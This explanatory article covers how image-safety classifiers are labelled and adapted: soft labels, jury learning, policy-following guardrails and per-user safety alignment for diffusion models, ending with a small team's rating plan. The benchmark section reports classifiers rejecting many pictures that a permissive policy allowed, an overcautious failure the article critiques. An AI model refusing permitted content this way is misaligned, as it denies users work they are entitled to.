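Developers can give each picture a soft label, which is the share of raters who call it unsafe. If 12 of 20 people call a picture unsafe, its label is 0.6. Recording only the majority's verdict of "unsafe" would discard most of the information in those ratings. A classifier trained on soft labels learns to predict what share of people would object, much as DPO can learn a 60/40 split when it is trained on every vote. Developers can then set a different threshold for each product without collecting new labels. A drawing app for schools might reject pictures with a predicted share above 0.1, while an app for adult artists might allow anything below 0.7.

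Soft labels need more raters, since a share based on three votes is very rough. They also treat every vote alike. Suppose 100 people rate a picture that mocks a minority. Eight of the ten raters from that minority object, and so do nine of the other 90. The soft label is 0.17, so the picture would pass even a fairly cautious threshold.

Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues discussed by Oesterling and colleagues, addresses this by modelling individual raters so that a developer can choose whose predicted votes to count. If the developer gave the minority in this example eight of 12 jury seats, about 57% of the jury would object. The choice of jury is a value judgement, but a developer can publish it and others can criticise it, which is harder with a panel of people who happened to be in the office.

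Jury models work best for people who have already labelled many items. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details hardly help predict how a new person will label text. A jury seat marked "Nigerian woman, 50" may therefore represent only the few such women in the data. Giving a group more seats also doesn't guarantee a stricter verdict. In DIVE, the Black raters were the only group to call one of the pictures safe.

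### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer can write a standard down and give it to the classifier along with each picture, instead of training the classifier on it. In principle, changing the rule then takes a few minutes of editing and no new labels. LlavaGuard partly works this way. A developer can exempt or adjust its nine categories of harm but can't add new ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text using a policy the developer writes.

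*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image classifiers follow a changed policy, using about 120 pictures. Half were unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set, and the rest were copies edited to remove the harmful detail, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled all of them under five written policies. The most permissive allowed almost everything, another allowed sexually suggestive content, and the strictest prohibited even a kiss. The share of pictures labelled unsafe ranged from none to 59%, depending on the policy.

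| Classifier | Almost everything allowed: pictures correctly passed | Suggestive content allowed: F1 | Kissing prohibited: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49% | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| The researchers' best version | 54% | 0.23 | 0.66 |

None of these classifiers followed the permissive policies well. LlavaGuard rejected about half of the pictures under a policy that, according to the human labels, allowed all of them. The higher scores under the strictest policy are little evidence that the classifiers followed it, because a program that called every picture unsafe would score about 0.74. Qwen2.5-VL, which has no special safety training, beat LlavaGuard under four of the five policies.

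Training on a single policy can make a classifier less flexible. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the most permissive policy, the model labeled everything safe, regardless of the policy it was given. Their method, which rewards correct verdicts under the policy supplied, helped only modestly. In one example, however, a model trained with it followed a policy that allowed historical displays of firearms and approved an image of a revolver in a museum, which an older classifier had rejected.

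The test is small, and some of its policies are deliberately strange. The most permissive policy also mentions limits on incitement and targeted harassment, so rejecting a violent or hateful picture did not always contradict the policy. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that editing a policy will change a classifier's outputs. They should test the classifier on pictures that the old and new policies treat differently.

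Research on text suggests some ways to manage the problem. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a classifier's internal state to predict which of its verdicts are likely to conflict with the developer's written policy. A developer could have people check those verdicts. The method needs access to that internal state, which companies that sell classifiers as a service may not give. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a language model to follow the policy without having to read it each time it answers. That saves computation, but the model would probably need more training each time the policy changed.

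A written policy imposes one standard on people who disagree, and a classifier that follows it perfectly will also enforce its mistakes. But outsiders can at least challenge the policy, as the Oversight Board did with Meta's rules on nipples.

### Adapting to the user

If people disagree about what they want to see, an image model could apply a different standard for each person. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) built such a system for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL, in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

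The system's 1,000 users are simulated. The researchers generated profiles with an age, gender, religion and state of health, then had the language model GPT-4.1-mini infer which of seven kinds of content each user would ban or allow. For example, the model inferred that a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression would ban sexual content and self-harm, but the researchers didn't ask any real woman who fits that profile.

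For each harmful concept, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe version of the same scene, and an image model drew both. The safe picture counted as preferred if a simulated user banned that kind of content, and the unsafe one did if the user allowed it. The researchers converted each user's profile into a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up only 16 KB. They then used a version of DPO to train an add-on to the image model, leaving the original model unchanged, so that the same prompt could produce different pictures for different users.

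The table shows how often two automatic filters judged pictures from the researchers' test prompts to be inappropriate.

| Safety training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 58.0% |
| SafetyDPO, one standard for everyone | 43.0% | 46.5% |
| Personalised, most permissive profile | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| Personalised, strictest profile | 20.3% | 9.6% |

The profile made a large difference on SDXL. On the older model, most of the reduction in inappropriate pictures occurred regardless of the profile. Even the most permissive user, who banned only non-consensual content, got about half as many as before, so that user may have received a stricter model than the profile called for.

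In a more direct test, a picture passed only if it left out what the user banned and clearly showed any allowed content the prompt asked for. With SDXL, 68% of the personalised pictures passed, compared with 57% for the best alternative, which used a language model to rewrite the prompts for each user. For simulated users who were not in the training data, the figures were 65% and 54%.

GPT-4.1-mini both generated the preferences and judged these tests. Three human experts agreed with its pass-or-fail verdicts 84% of the time on a sample of 120 cases. Three experts also checked 300 examples from the dataset for whether the unsafe picture showed the intended harm and whether the rewritten prompt removed it, and their agreement with one another had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83. Neither check tested whether real people with these profiles would want these settings.

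Developers may not need users' demographic profiles. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 51% of pictures passed when the system was given only the categories a user banned or allowed, and 38% when it was given only the profile. Using both raised this to 64%, but the judge was also given the profile, and the preferences had been inferred from it. Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems let users choose their settings instead of guessing them.

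Personal settings can protect only the person looking at a picture. A man who makes a nude picture of a colleague doesn't object to seeing it, so his settings don't protect the colleague. The seven adjustable categories include harassment and hate, so if a simulated user tolerates harassment, the training treats the harassing picture as the better one. Lei and colleagues therefore propose a "Universal Safety Floor" that no user can switch off, with sexual images of children as the main example.

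Someone still has to decide what belongs in the floor, the set of content that is suppressed for everyone. The researchers' design includes political content, along with illegal activity and intellectual property infringement. Many people would consider political cartoons the least appropriate of these to suppress.

Settings based on location could also let a government require a strict profile for everyone in its territory. If it banned pictures of two men kissing, the model would draw something else for gay users there without telling them. Even if most residents supported the ban, that wouldn't make it right, as Jiang and colleagues point out about social norms. But a global policy can impose one country's taste on the rest. The danger is smaller when users choose the setting, can see that it is on and can change it.

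### A small team with three raters

Suppose three colleagues want to use 2,000 generated pictures to train an illustration app for adults. They should first decide which questions not to settle by vote. They exclude any sexual picture of someone who looks under 18, and follow the law on reporting suspected abuse images instead of passing them round for labels. They also exclude sexualised pictures of identifiable people, because raters can't tell from a picture whether the person consented. Whether the app may draw nude imaginary adults is a product decision, so the team decides once and publishes the decision.

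Next, developers list what raters can observe, such as visible genitals, a sexual act, an open wound, or a medical setting. One question still requires judgment: "Would an adult who asked for something else be upset to get this picture?" It specifies a viewer and a situation so that raters don't each have to imagine their own.

All three then label the same 100 pictures without consulting one another. *PainterBench* (2026), a study of drawings by AI models, uses a pilot of 30 drawings in this way to decide how many ratings to buy. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters needed for an average with a reliability of 0.75:

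k = 3 × (1 − r) / r

If r is 0.80 for visible genitals, one rater per image is enough, and the team can divide the images among its raters. The evaluative question needs seven raters per image if r is 0.30. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of r, and that estimate applies only to raters like these three.

Hiring experts may not resolve the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.27. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and their disagreements reflected different clinical approaches rather than random mistakes. A majority vote among three such experts therefore depends on which approach two of them happen to share.

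Suppose the team can label 1,500 of its pictures from the observable facts and the written policy. The three colleagues judge the other 500 and disagree on 180. They send those 180, plus 60 chosen at random from the 320 they agreed on, to 20 outside raters from different countries and backgrounds. That takes 4,800 ratings, or about 13 hours at ten seconds each. If the outside raters overturn six of the 60, roughly a tenth of the team's unanimous verdicts are doubtful, and it would be worth sending them the other 260.

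The team trains the model on the policy's verdict for the 1,500 pictures and the share of votes for the rest. They test it with new prompts and people who supplied no training labels. The test includes requests the model should still fulfil, such as a diagram of a breast examination, to check whether it has learned to avoid too much.

Their report should include the policy, the raters' backgrounds, the individual votes, the agreement on each question and the number of pictures that needed a judgement. The team could truthfully report no disagreement on 91% of the 2,000 pictures, even though the three colleagues split on 36% of those they had to judge for themselves.
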